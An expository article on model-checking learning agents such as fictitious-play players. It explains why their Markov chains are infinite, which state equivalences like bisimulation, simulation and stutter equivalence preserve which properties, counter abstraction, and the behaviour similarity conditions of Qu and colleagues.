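# Merging States by Behavioural Similarity in the Verification of Learning Agents

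## Learning players as a Markov chain, and why its state space is infinite

Model checking is a verification method in which a program builds a model of everything a system can do and searches it to establish whether some property holds. The search is sure to end only if the model is finite. A learning agent may make the model infinite, because every observation shifts the agent's beliefs a little and the shifted beliefs make a new state. Merging states by behavioural similarity is a proposed remedy. If two states lead to the same behaviour from then on, the program can treat them as one and explore only the first, which may reduce an infinite model to a few states.

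The proposal comes from Michalis Smyrnakis, Hongyang Qu and Sandor Veres, control engineers at the University of Sheffield, who wanted to know how well teams of robots coordinate when they can watch each other but hardly communicate. In *A Verification Framework for Fictitious Play Based Learning Algorithms*, Smyrnakis, Qu and Veres (2014) considered problems such as getting two drones to pick different altitudes to avoid a collision, or two radio transmitters to pick different channels. Qu, Smyrnakis and Veres (2016) describe the method at length in *SMCL* (short for "Stochastic Model Checker for Learning in Games"). Both papers treat coordination as a game that the agents play repeatedly.

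### Games, best responses and equilibria

A game in strategic form has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a reward for each player under every joint action, which consists of one action per player. The Sheffield papers use a very small coordination game as an example, in which player 1 chooses b1 or b2 and player 2 chooses a1 or a2. Each cell gives player 1's reward, then player 2's.

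| | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| b2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players gain if their choices have the same number, and neither gains anything otherwise.

A strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own actions. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action, and a mixed strategy spreads it over several. A player who holds beliefs about the opponent can work out the expected reward of each action, which is the average of its possible rewards weighted by how likely the player thinks each opposing action is. If player 1 believes that player 2 will choose a1 with probability p, then b1 has an expected reward of p and b2 has an expected reward of 1 − p. The best response is the action with the highest expected reward, which is b1 if p is above one half and b2 if it is below. Qu and colleagues break ties by numbering the actions in advance and having the player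 take the tied action with the lowest number.

Smooth best response replaces this sharp choice with a lottery that favours the better action. A player chooses action a with probability

exp(r(a)/τ) / Σ exp(r(a′)/τ),

where r(a) is the expected reward of a, the sum runs over all the player's actions a′, and τ is a positive number usually known as the temperature. A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, and a low one makes it nearly certain. Take expected rewards of 0.511 and 0.489. At τ = 0.01 the better action is e^2.2, or about nine, times as likely as the worse one, which gives it a probability of 0.90. At τ = 1 its probability is only about 0.505. At τ = 0.0001 nobody could tell the lottery from an exact best response.

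A Nash equilibrium is a joint strategy from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The coordination game has two in pure strategies, (b1, a1) and (b2, a2), and each gives both players a payoff of 1. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player picks either action with probability one half. Both actions are equally good against such an opponent, so neither player gains by switching. However, the players coordinate only half the time, and their average payoff is one half.

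### Fictitious play and two variants

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is the standard example of a learning rule in game theory. Each player assumes that the opponent draws every action from one fixed mixed strategy, estimates that strategy from the actions seen so far, and plays a best response to the estimate. In practice the player keeps a weight κ(a) for each opposing action a, with some positive starting value. After round t the weights are

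κₜ(a) = κₜ₋₁(a) + 1 if the opponent played a in round t, and κₜ(a) = κₜ₋₁(a) otherwise,

and the player's belief σₜ(a) is κₜ(a) divided by the sum of all the weights. Qu and colleagues scale the starting weights to add up to 1, so the sum after t rounds is t + 1. The same rule can then take the form

σₜ(a) = (1 − 1/(t+1)) σₜ₋₁(a) + (1/(t+1)) I(a),

where I(a) is 1 if the opponent has just played a and 0 if not. Each new observation moves the belief by less than the one before. After a thousand rounds a player hardly reacts to anything, which is sensible against an opponent with a fixed strategy and rather less so against one who is also learning.

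Geometric fictitious play keeps the step size constant. Smyrnakis and Leslie (2011), in *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play*, give its formula, which with the letter α for the constant reads

σₜ(a) = (1 − α) σₜ₋₁(a) + α I(a), with 0 < α < 1.

An observation made k rounds ago now counts for only (1 − α)^k as much as the latest one. (Qu and colleagues print the same time index on both sides of this equation, which must be a slip, since the belief would then be defined by itself.)

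A constant α has to suit how fast the opponent changes, which a player seldom knows in advance. Smyrnakis and Leslie therefore let the rate of forgetting adapt. In adaptive forgetting factor fictitious play, a player multiplies all the old weights by a factor λ before adding 1 to the weight of the latest action. With λ = 1 this is ordinary fictitious play, and with λ = 0 the player responds only to the opponent's last move. After each round the player calculates the probability that its current beliefs gave to the opponent's actual action, and adjusts λ slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability.

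### Turning the players into a Markov chain

A discrete-time Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on earlier ones. The chain has an initial state, and labels mark the states in which a fact of interest holds, such as both players having chosen the same number.

A probabilistic model checker determines whether such a chain has a given property. Fecher, Huth and colleagues, in *PCTL Model Checking of Markov Chains*, give the example of requiring a network to elect a device as leader with probability at least 0.999. Kwiatkowska, in *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games*, mentions the probability of a critical failure and the expected time until a process terminates. For learning players, the natural question is how likely they are to end up in a given equilibrium.

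The long-run behaviour of a finite Markov chain depends on its bottom strongly connected components, or BSCCs. A BSCC is a set of states that can all reach one another and that the process never leaves. A finite chain eventually enters a BSCC with probability 1, so a program can find the BSCCs, compute the probability of reaching each, and use these to determine the system's long-run behaviour.

The players' latest actions do not contain enough information to serve as a state, because under fictitious play the same joint action can be followed by different play depending on what came before it. Qu and colleagues therefore define a learning state, which consists of the players' current joint strategy and every parameter their learning rules need. For fictitious play, the parameters are the weights that each player holds over the others' actions. Geometric fictitious play adds α, and the adaptive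 version adds λ along with the running totals and derivatives that a player uses to compute the next λ. The future then depends only on the current learning state, so the learning process is a Markov chain.

The program builds the chain starting from the initial learning state. For each joint action with nonzero probability, it updates the weights and adds an arrow labelled with that probability to the resulting state. It then repeats this from each new state.

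### The coordination game, branch by branch

Qu and colleagues give player 1 the starting weights 0.511 on a1 and 0.489 on a2, and player 2 the weights 0.489 on b1 and 0.511 on b2. So player 1 leans very slightly towards b1 and player 2 very slightly towards a2, which is a mismatch. In the first round both use smooth best response with τ = 0.01, and from the second round on they use exact best response. By the calculation above, player 1 opens with b1 with probability 0.90, and player 2 opens with a2 with probability 0.90. The players choose independently, so the four openings have these probabilities:

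- (b1, a1): about 0.09
- (b1, a2): about 0.81
- (b2, a1): about 0.01
- (b2, a2): about 0.09

If the players open with (b1, a1), player 1's weights become 1.511 and 0.489, and player 2's become 1.489 and 0.511. Each now expects the other to choose action 1, and so chooses action 1 too. Every further round strengthens both beliefs, so the players never switch. In the same way, the opening (b2, a2) leads both players to choose action 2 forever. The two openings have a combined probability of 0.18. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, state the general result that once players under fictitious play reach a strict Nash equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone is strictly worse off, they play it forever.

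The other two openings are mismatches. The next table follows them for four rounds and gives player 1's weights on a1 and a2 after each round. Player 2's weights on b2 and b1, respectively, are the same two numbers, because a mismatch always raises the corresponding weight for both players.

| Round | 0.81 branch: play | Weights after it | 0.01 branch: play | Weights after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
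| 1 | (b1, a2) | 0.511, 1.489 | (b2, a1) | 1.511, 0.489 |
| 2 | (b2, a1) | 1.511, 1.489 | (b1, a2) | 1.511, 1.489 |
| 3 | (b1, a2) | 1.511, 2.489 | (b1, a2) | 1.511, 2.489 |
| 4 | (b2, a1) | 2.511, 2.489 | (b2, a1) | 2.511, 2.489 |

In the 0.81 branch, player 1 sees a2 and switches to b2 to match it, but player 2 switches to a1 at the same time for the same reason. Both then switch back, and they continue this way for ever, earning nothing in any round. In the 0.01 branch, they play (b1, a2) in both rounds 2 and 3 before settling into the same alternation. This shows that actions alone cannot serve as states, because (b1, a2) is followed by itself after round 2 but by a different pair of actions after round 3.

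After two rounds these branches are in the same learning state, because in each the players have made both mismatches once and fictitious play ignores the order. From the third round on, the branches are identical. Qu and colleagues describe the 0.01 branch as the same cycle running one round behind, but the update rule does not support this. The total probability of ending in the alternation is 0.82.

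The players' beliefs, meanwhile, approach the mixed equilibrium of one half for each action, so by that measure they are learning to play it. But they get a reward of 0 in every round, whereas the mixed equilibrium would give them one half on average. Fudenberg and Kreps use a similar example, a battle of the sexes in which the players fail to coordinate in every round, to argue that convergence of observed frequencies is a poor test of whether anyone has learned an equilibrium.

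The cycle depends heavily on the payoffs but little on the exact starting weights. Any normalised weights that lean player 1 towards b1 and player 2 towards a2 lead to the same alternation after a mismatched opening. Sela and Herreiner (1997), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, prove that in almost every coordination game with two actions each, players who use fictitious play coordinate from some round on with probability 1. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, which includes the game with rewards of 1 and 0. Sela and Herreiner add that even there the players will coordinate if their beliefs and payoffs are rational numbers, but the Sheffield weights are a counterexample. Their argument relies on a round in which a player is exactly indifferent, so that a random tie-break can make the players coordinate. Here player 1's two weights are never equal, because they always differ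 by 0.022 plus a whole number.

### Why no learning state comes back

The actions in the alternating branches repeat every two rounds, but no path passes through the same learning state twice, because each player's weights add up to t + 1 after t rounds. This holds for fictitious play in every game, even in branches that have locked into an equilibrium. In those branches the players repeat the same actions for ever, while the weight on one action grows from 1.511 to 2.511, 3.511 and so on.

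Storing beliefs in place of raw weights would not help. In the alternation, player 1's belief in a1 after 2k rounds is

(k + 0.511) / (2k + 1) = 1/2 + 0.011/(2k + 1),

which is a different number for every k. After odd rounds the belief lies below one half and creeps up towards it. Besides, a belief alone would not determine the next belief under fictitious play, because the step size depends on how many rounds have gone by.

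Geometric fictitious play has no growing total, but its state space is also infinite. With α = 0.1 and the opening (b1, a2), player 1's belief in a1 runs 0.460, 0.514, 0.463, 0.516, alternately approaching 0.474 and 0.526. The distance to those values is multiplied by 0.81 every two rounds and never reaches zero, so the belief keeps taking new values.

So a program that merges only identical states will never finish, even in this tiny game. The full chain also has no bottom strongly connected component (BSCC), which is a set of states that can all reach one another and that the process never leaves, because the process never returns to a state. The usual method for answering long-run questions needs BSCCs, so it can't be applied here, even though following the branches by hand shows exactly what happens in the long run. Qu and colleagues allow exploration to stop at a fixed depth, which keeps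 the model finite but leaves out everything that happens after that depth.

Only the first round of this chain is random. After that, both players use exact best response with a fixed rule for ties, so every later state has exactly one successor. The chain therefore consists of four deterministic paths from a single starting state, two of which join after the second round. It contains 3t + 2 states after t rounds, or about three thousand after a thousand rounds, which a computer can easily handle. The state space is infinite because each path keeps reaching new states. If the players used smooth best response in every round, the number of possible states per round would also grow, with up to (t + 1)² different sets of weights possible after t rounds.

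The random choice in the first round also determines all the probabilities. At τ = 1, the chance of locking into an equilibrium rises from 0.18 to almost exactly one half, the highest value any temperature gives with these weights. As τ approaches zero, the chance falls to zero and the players mismatch in every round. Qu and colleagues present one smooth round followed by exact best response as a simple compromise between exploring and settling down. For verification, this means that a probability such as 0.18 reflects the first-round draw at least as much as the learning rule.

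### Why not simulate, and where the idea came from

Researchers usually study such a rule by running it many times. Smyrnakis and colleagues objected in 2014 that one run reveals only one outcome, that there is no criterion for how many runs are enough, and that rare outcomes may never turn up. For example, a hundred random runs miss the 0.01 branch with a probability of more than a third, and one needs about 300 to see it with 95 per cent confidence. The objection is easy to answer in this set-up because only the opening is random. One can start a run from each of the four joint actions and weight the results by the known probabilities. Two players with m actions each would need at most m² runs. A proof that two states behave alike would still add something, because no finite run can establish that a pattern continues for ever.

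In a two-page paper presented at the University of Sheffield Engineering Symposium on 24 June 2014, Smyrnakis and colleagues made the central suggestion that if two states have similar behaviour, the program should expand only one of them. They wrote that the game can be proved to behave the same from both, but did not give the proof. An extended abstract followed in 2015 at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. *Behaviour Analysis of Mixed Game-Theoretic Learning Algorithms* (Smyrnakis, Qu and Veres, 2015) applied the idea to teams whose members use different learning rules, and described the reduced model as capturing an equilibrium in a BSCC.

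The definition and the attempted proof appear only in the 2016 preprint. The relation links an earlier learning state to a later one if their joint strategies are equal and several conditions on expected rewards hold. No journal or conference version seems to exist. In July 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp listed the work only as a preprint on its page *Hongyang Qu 0001*. The University of Sheffield's repository entry, last modified in July 2026, still gives its status as submitted, and the entry's link to a "published version" leads back to the preprint. Smyrnakis, Qu and Veres published together again in 2017, 2018 and 2020, under titles about robot coordination and adaptive learning.

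## Which state equivalences preserve which properties

Smyrnakis and colleagues suggested expanding only one of two states that behave similarly. How similar the states must be depends on the property being checked. For example, checking whether two robots ever coordinate allows more merging than checking how many rounds they need. Probabilistic bisimulation, the strictest of the usual relations, preserves the answer to almost any question about a Markov chain, while looser relations merge more states but preserve fewer answers.

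### Bisimulation and the quotient

Bisimulation comes from the study of programs without randomness. Larsen and Skou (1989) adapted it to probabilistic systems in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing*. Mathematicians already knew much the same idea for Markov chains as lumpability, which John Kemeny and Laurie Snell described in a 1960 textbook.

Write P(s, C) for the total probability of moving in one step from state s into a set of states C. Let R be an equivalence relation, which divides the states into classes. R is a bisimulation if any two related states s and t meet two conditions:

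1. s and t carry the same labels.
2. P(s, C) = P(t, C) for every class C.

The second condition, the transfer condition, requires related states to move into each class of R with the same total probability. For instance, s may move to one state with probability 1/2 while t moves to two states with probability 1/4 each, provided all three belong to the same class. If s and t have only one successor each, R must relate those two successors. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them.

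The quotient is the smaller chain with one state for each class. Its probability of moving from class C to class D is P(s, D), where s is any state in C. This is well defined because, under the transfer condition, every state in C has the same probability of moving to D (Katoen, 2018, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*).

The coordination game from the previous section has a very small quotient. Label each learning state with the joint strategy that the players are about to use. The infinitely many learning states then fall into six classes:

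| Class | Players are about to play | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| Start | the first-round lottery | L1 (0.09), L2 (0.09), Y (0.81), Z (0.01) |
| L1 | (b1, a1) | L1 |
| L2 | (b2, a2) | L2 |
| X | (b1, a2) | Y |
| Y | (b2, a1) | X |
| Z | (b1, a2) | X |

L1 and L2 contain the states in which the players have locked into an equilibrium, and X and Y contain those in which they alternate endlessly. Z contains a single state, which follows the 0.01 opening and leads to (b1, a2) twice in a row. The states in L1 have different weights, but the players do the same thing from all of them. We can draw up this table only if we already know that the alternation never stops, which follows from the arithmetic of the weights.

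The proof that reachability probabilities survive takes only a few lines. Let G be a set of goal states that the labels pick out, so that each class lies wholly inside or wholly outside G. Let xₙ(s) be the probability of reaching G from s within n steps. Related states have the same x₀, which is 1 inside G and 0 outside. Now suppose that xₙ is constant on each class, and write xₙ(C) for its value on C. For a state s outside G,

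xₙ₊₁(s) = Σ P(s, u) xₙ(u) = Σ P(s, C) xₙ(C),

where the first sum runs over states u and the second over classes C. A related state t has the same P(t, C), so xₙ₊₁(t) = xₙ₊₁(s). The quotient obeys the same equation from the same starting values, so it gives the same probabilities. Letting n grow without limit gives the probability of ever reaching G. Nothing here requires the chain to be finite, and Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, likewise define bisimulation for chains with countably many states.

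### What else bisimulation preserves

Model checkers test properties written in a formal language, which for Markov chains is often probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A PCTL formula combines labels with "and" and "not", and it can bound the probability that something happens in the next step, eventually, or within n steps. Formulas can be nested, for example to check whether the players have a probability of at least 0.15 of reaching a state from which they are certain to coordinate in every later round. The larger logic PCTL* also allows free combinations of conditions on a whole run, such as "the players coordinate infinitely often and never play (b2, a2)".

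Bisimulation preserves both logics. For PCTL the converse also holds. Katoen gives the theorem that two states are bisimilar if and only if they satisfy the same PCTL formulas. A program that must check every PCTL formula correctly therefore cannot merge states that are not bisimilar, and a single formula that holds in one state and fails in another shows that the two are not bisimilar. For example, the formula "with probability 1, the players are about to play (b2, a1) in the next state" holds in X and fails in Z, so X and Z are not bisimilar, although the players do the same thing next in both.

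Merging also preserves long-run probabilities, as long as they concern labels. By the same induction as above, the probability of being in a given class after n steps is the same in the chain and in its quotient for every n, and a long-run share is a limit of averages of these probabilities. In the coordination game, the quotient has three BSCCs: {L1}, {L2} and {X, Y}. The process enters {X, Y} with probability 0.82 and then spends half its time in X, so the expected long-run share of rounds with (b1, a2) is 0.41. The original chain has no BSCC, and each individual learning state has a long-run share of zero, so the usual method of analysis works only after merging.

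Expected rewards need an extra condition, which is that related states carry equal rewards. If r(s) is the reward in state s and vₙ(s) is the expected total over n rounds, then

vₙ₊₁(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s, C) vₙ(C),

and related states give the same result only if their r agrees. Katoen, Kemna and colleagues (2007), in *Bisimulation minimisation mostly speeds up probabilistic model checking*, report the corresponding preservation results for logics with rewards. The condition is easy to meet for the payoffs of a game, which depend only on the joint action. It is hard to meet for the players' own estimates. In L1 the real payoff is always 1, but player 1's expected reward from b1 climbs from 0.756 to 0.837 to 0.878 as the evidence builds up. Labels that recorded these estimates would separate all the states in L1 and make the quotient infinite again. (Nash equilibria raise a further problem, because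 they depend on what a player would earn by deviating, and the chain contains no deviations.)

The choice of labels determines how much bisimulation can merge. In an exercise sheet from RWTH Aachen, a six-state chain with no labels collapses to a single state with a transition to itself. Katoen and colleagues tailor the relation to the property being checked. They require related states to agree only on the formulas that occur in that property, rather than on all labels. This merges more states and still gives the right answer for that property.

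### Simulation in one direction

One state simulates another if it can match everything the other does, even if the other cannot match it in return. Zhang, Hermanns and colleagues define simulation through a weight function in *Flow Faster*. For t to simulate s, the two states must have the same labels, and we must be able to divide the probability of each successor of s among successors of t that simulate it, without assigning any successor of t more probability than t gives it. The rest of t's probability may go to any state.

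*Lumping Simulation* (Jansen, 2013) gives an example that shows why a one-way relation such as simulation is useful. A specification requires a system to work correctly with probability at least 0.8 and allows any behaviour otherwise. As a chain, its initial state moves to "correct" with probability 0.8 and leaves the remaining 0.2 unspecified. The real system moves to "correct" with probability 0.9 and to "failure" with probability 0.1. It simulates the specification, so any lower bound on the probability of good behaviour carries over from the specification to the system. Lower bounds do not always carry over in the other direction, since the system reaches "correct" with probability at least 0.85 but the specification guarantees only 0.8.

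Upper bounds on bad behaviour carry over in the opposite direction, from the system to the specification. The system fails with probability at most 0.1, so the same bound holds for the specification. The specification also satisfies "at most 0.05", because its filled-in part never reaches "failure", but the system violates that bound. Jansen states the general rule for live formulas, which demand enough good behaviour, and safe formulas, which limit the bad. Exactly which PCTL formulas are live or safe is less settled. *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) extends an earlier list of safe formulas and finds an earlier list of live ones inconsistent with its own definition.

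All this depends on the missing 0.2. If the specification assigned that probability to "failure", the real system would no longer simulate it, since 0.1 cannot match 0.2. More generally, if the outgoing probabilities of every state add up to 1, the weight function uses up all the probability on both sides. It therefore also works in reverse, so s simulates t whenever t simulates s, and simulation in this strict sense coincides with bisimulation. Learning players always have a next round, so the outgoing probabilities in their chains do add up to 1. A one-way relation between their states therefore either violates the weight-function condition somewhere or relates only bisimilar states.

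### Ignoring how long things take

Stutter equivalence ignores how many steps in a row a label is repeated. Spork and colleagues give a precise version for Markov chains, called weak bisimulation. Related states must have the same labels and, for every other class C, the same probability of reaching C along a path on which the label does not change before the process enters C. Branching bisimulation instead requires the path to stay inside the original class until it enters C, but on Markov chains it relates the same states as weak bisimulation.

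Two pairs of players start out mismatched, and each pair stays coordinated once it has coordinated. The first pair has a 1/2 chance of coordinating in each round, and the second has a 1/4 chance. Both pairs are certain to coordinate eventually, so their starting states are stutter equivalent. But the first pair needs two rounds on average and the second needs four, and their chances of coordinating within one round also differ.

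Stutter equivalence preserves the order of events and the probability that they ever happen, but not deadlines or averages over time, including long-run shares. For example, players who alternate between two joint actions spend half their time on each. If they played the first action twice before each switch, they would spend two thirds of their time on it, yet the two patterns are stutter-equivalent. Formulas about the next step or a number of steps are also not preserved. Simulation has a weak version too, which Zhang and colleagues describe as preserving safe PCTL formulas without the "next" operator.

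In the coordination game, X and Z are stutter equivalent because, from either state, the players play only (b1, a2) until they switch to (b2, a1). Merging them leaves five states. The merged model correctly describes everything that eventually happens, but its timing of the 0.01 branch is off by one round.

### Agreeing only on the next action

An equivalence that merges two states only because the players are about to do the same thing guarantees nothing about the following round. In the coordination game, a program that merges states this way can even give different answers depending on the order of its search.

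If the program explores round by round, it finds Y and Z after the first round and keeps both. The successor of Y is a state in X, where the players are about to play (b1, a2). They are about to do the same in Z, so the program redirects Y's outgoing edge to Z. The successor of Z is also a state in X, so the program redirects Z's outgoing edge back to Z. In the finished model, the players end up playing (b1, a2) forever with probability 0.82, whereas in reality they alternate.

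If the program follows the 0.81 branch to the end first, it finds Y, then a state in X, and then another state in Y, which it correctly merges with the earlier one. When it reaches Z later, it merges Z into X. The long-run probabilities are now correct, but only by luck. Both searches also give a correct payoff of zero for the mismatched players, which might lead someone to trust the wrong model.

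The table below shows what each relation preserves. For simulation, "lower bound" means that the value in the simulated state is at most the value in the state that simulates it. The reward row assumes that related states have equal rewards and, for simulation, that no reward is negative.

| Property | Bisimulation | Stutter equivalence | One-way simulation | Same next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
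| Probability of ever reaching a label | yes | yes | lower bound | no |
| Probability of reaching it within n steps | yes | no | lower bound | no |
| Probability of keeping a label for ever from some point on | yes | yes | lower bound | no |
| Long-run share of rounds with a label | yes | no | lower bound | no |
| Expected total reward over n rounds | yes | no | lower bound | no |
| PCTL formulas | all | those without "next" or step counts | live ones one way, safe ones the other | none beyond the current action |

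*Comparative branching-time semantics for Markov chains* (Baier, Katoen and colleagues, 2005) arranges the strong and weak versions of simulation and bisimulation in one spectrum and matches them to the logics.

### Merging during exploration

The standard way to compute a quotient is partition refinement. It first puts all states with the same labels into one block. It then splits any block whose states differ in their probability of entering some block, and repeats this until no block needs splitting. The method is fast, with a running time roughly proportional to the number of transitions times the logarithm of the number of states. But Dehnert, Katoen and Parker (2013) note that such algorithms typically need the entire reachable state space before they start. For fictitious play, the entire reachable state space can never be built.

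The alternative is to merge states while building the model. Whenever the program generates a new state u, it looks for a state it has already kept that is related to u. If it finds one, it redirects the edge to that state and discards u without exploring its successors. If every path eventually reaches a state already kept, the search ends.

Merging states this way is sound if the relation links only bisimilar states. Each redirected edge then ends in the same class as before, so every kept state still moves into each class C with its original probability P(s, C). The proof for reachability uses only these probabilities, so it applies unchanged to the merged model. If the program's test misses some matches, it may keep several states from the same class, which uses more memory but does not change the answers.

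The relation need not be symmetric, which matters because a program always compares an old state with a newer one. If related states have equal labels, and their successors can be paired off in equal amounts of probability so that the relation holds for every pair, then the smallest equivalence containing the relation is a bisimulation. Each pair of successors lies either inside or outside any given class C of that equivalence, so related states have the same probability of moving into C. The same is true of any two equivalent states, because a chain of related states connects them.

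Without the transfer condition, the argument fails at its first step. Two states may agree on the current strategies and many other features, but if their successors differ, a redirected edge leads the search to a state with the wrong future behaviour. Checking a few more rounds doesn't solve this, because a difference might first appear in the round after the last check. In a finite model the program can check every pair it relies on, but in an infinite one someone must prove beforehand that whenever two states pass the test, their successors pass it too. Behaviour similarity, the relation that Qu and colleagues check during exploration, needs such a proof.

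Requiring exact equality also makes bisimilarity fragile. Spork and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small change to one transition probability can mean two bisimilar states are no longer bisimilar, which is a reason to study approximate versions.

### Fewer states or finitely many

A relation that greatly shrinks finite models may still not make an infinite one finite. Katoen and colleagues tested bisimulation on finite models of two protocols. The first, Crowds, hides who is visiting a website by passing requests randomly around a group. Its largest model had 2,464,168 states and the quotient had 221, which cut the total time from 20.6 to about 4.2 seconds. For one version of the second, a leader-election protocol, merging reduced the states from 196,622 to 10 but saved no time, because the merging took 175 milliseconds and checking the original model took only 165.

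Merging states makes an infinite model finite only if the relation has finitely many classes among the reachable states, and a large reduction factor does not guarantee this. Two players with two actions each can produce 4^t histories in t rounds, but these give at most (t + 1)² sets of weights, because fictitious play ignores the order of past actions. After 20 rounds, this means at most 441 sets of weights instead of about a trillion histories. Merging histories with equal weights is sound, but the model is still infinite. The six classes of the coordination game cover all rounds, so merging makes that model finite.

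### Counter abstraction in dispersion games

Two years before the Sheffield proposal, Hao, Song and colleagues (2012) published a sound reduction for learning agents in *Probabilistic Model Checking Multi-agent Behaviors in Dispersion Games Using Counter Abstraction*. In a dispersion game, every agent picks from the same list of actions and prefers one that few others choose, as when computers share a workload. An outcome is maximally dispersed if no agent could reach a less crowded action by switching alone.

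The agents follow what the paper calls the basic simple strategy, which requires as many actions as agents. Each agent starts with a random action. An agent that is alone on its action keeps it. The others choose uniformly at random among the actions that did not have exactly one taker in the last round.

Two agents with two actions have four possible outcomes. If both agents chose the same action, whether 1 or 2, neither action was chosen by exactly one agent, so each agent picks again from both actions and all four outcomes have probability 1/4. If the agents chose different actions, they keep them for ever.

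| From | to (1, 1) | to (1, 2) | to (2, 1) | to (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Counter abstraction records how many agents chose each action and drops the information about who they were. The outcomes (1, 2) and (2, 1) become one state, and three states remain:

| From | to both on 1 | to one on each | to both on 2 |
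|---|---|---|---|
| both on 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| one on each | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both on 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The transfer condition holds because (1, 2) and (2, 1) both stay in their common class with probability 1. From a clash, the agents separate with probability 1/2 in each round, so they are certain to separate eventually and take two rounds on average. If "dispersed" is the only label of interest, the two clashes are also bisimilar, and two states are enough.

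The merging would be wrong if the labels identified individual agents, because agent 1 keeps playing action 1 forever from (1, 2) but never plays it from (2, 1). Hao and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to properties that do not depend on the agents' identities. They prove it by grouping the paths of the original chain so that each group has the same total probability as one path of the abstract chain.

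Symmetry gives a shorter proof. All the agents use the same rule, which depends only on the counts, so rearranging the agents in the same way in an outcome and its successor leaves the probability of that step unchanged. Two outcomes with equal counts differ only by such a rearrangement. Each class contains every rearrangement of its members, so the rearrangement maps each class onto itself, and both outcomes have the same probability of moving into any given class.

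With n agents and n actions, there are nⁿ outcomes. Each abstract state corresponds to a row of n agents and n − 1 dividers, where the dividers separate agents taking one action from those taking the next. The dividers can occupy any n − 1 of the 2n − 1 positions in the row, so there are (2n−1 choose n−1) abstract states.

| Agents and actions | Outcomes | Abstract states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
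| 3 | 27 | 10 |
| 5 | 3125 | 126 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 92,378 |

If the number of actions is fixed, the gain is larger still. For two actions, 2ⁿ outcomes shrink to n + 1 counts.

Hao and colleagues also checked an extended strategy for unequal numbers of agents n and actions k. An agent keeps its action if the number of agents on that action, m, is at most n/k rounded down. Otherwise it stays with probability (n/k)/m, and if it leaves, it picks at random among the actions with fewer agents than n/k rounded up. Earlier simulations had suggested that this strategy always leads to a permanent, maximally dispersed outcome. Model checking showed that, in the cases tested, it fails to do so whenever n is greater than k and not a multiple of k.

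With three agents and two actions, the best possible outcome is a split of two against one. In a split, the agent on its own stays, and each of the other two leaves with probability 1/4. Both leave at once with probability 1/16, which puts all three agents on the same action. Each agent then stays or switches with probability 1/2, which restores a split with probability 3/4, so returning to a split takes 4/3 rounds on average. The values 1/16 and 4/3 match the paper's figures of 0.0625 and 1.33. Labelling the eight outcomes "split" or "bunched" reduces them to two states. The agents never settle for good, but in the long run they are split in 12/13 of rounds, or about 92 per cent.

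In most cases, the abstraction greatly reduced the model checker's state count and running time. With six agents and two actions, the number of states fell from 242,602 to 400 and the time from 126.7 seconds to 0.061. These state counts exceed the number of outcomes because they include intermediate steps within a round. Without the abstraction, 16 of the 27 cases exceeded a ten-minute limit; with it, every case took less than 40 seconds. For two agents and four actions, however, the abstract model was larger, with 512 states against 386. This is probably because it runs one process per action instead of one per agent, so it needs more processes when actions outnumber agents.

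Despite such results, Parker (2023) judged in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* that progress with counter abstraction and similar techniques remained limited in probabilistic model checking. The agents in the dispersion games also use unusually little history, reacting only to the last outcome, so their model is finite even before any states are merged. Under fictitious play, dropping the agents' identities would still leave infinitely many states.

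## The behaviour similarity relation for fictitious play

Under fictitious play the weights keep growing, so a useful relation must not depend on their size but must still separate states from which the players will later act differently. Qu and colleagues first compare the players' joint strategies, and then the expected rewards on which those strategies are based.

The first comparison is useful because best response maps a player's infinitely many possible beliefs to a few actions. The coordination game has only four pure joint strategies, so among any five learning states after the opening round, at least two must share one. Under smooth best response, every change in belief would change the lottery slightly, so no two states of the alternation would have exactly equal strategies. The definition therefore applies to players who use exact best response, apart from the lottery in the first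 round.

Equal strategies alone do not justify merging states, as the previous section showed. Expected rewards add some of the missing information, namely how much higher the chosen action's expected reward is than those of the other actions, and which of the others is closing that gap.

### The five conditions

Let s₁ be a learning state that the program generated after t₁ rounds, and s₂ one that it generated later, after t₂ rounds, with t₁ ≤ t₂. Let r₁(a) and r₂(a) be a player's expected rewards from action a in s₁ and s₂. Then s₁ is behaviour similar to s₂, written s₁ ⪯ s₂, if their joint strategies are equal and conditions 6.1 to 6.5 hold for every player. Each player therefore has the same chosen action, c, in both states. The predecessor of a state is the state from which the program generated it.

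| Condition | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | always | The action whose expected reward rose most in the last update is the same in s₁ and s₂. |
| 6.2 | both predecessors had the same joint strategy as s₁ and s₂ | For every unchosen action a, r₂(a) − r₁(a) ≤ r₂(c) − r₁(c), or else c is the best reply to what the opponents are playing. |
| 6.3 | a path of n steps leads from s₁ to s₂ | Replaying the path's joint actions from both states gives equal joint strategies after every step, and the rewards of the actions played do not rise (fictitious play) or do not fall (discounted variants). |
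| 6.4 | s₂ is the direct successor of s₁, so n = 1 | r₂(c) ≥ r₁(c). |
| 6.5 | no path leads from s₁ to s₂ | The predecessors had equal joint strategies and r₂(c) ≥ r₁(c). Discounted variants also need r₂(a) > r₁(a) for every unchosen action a. |

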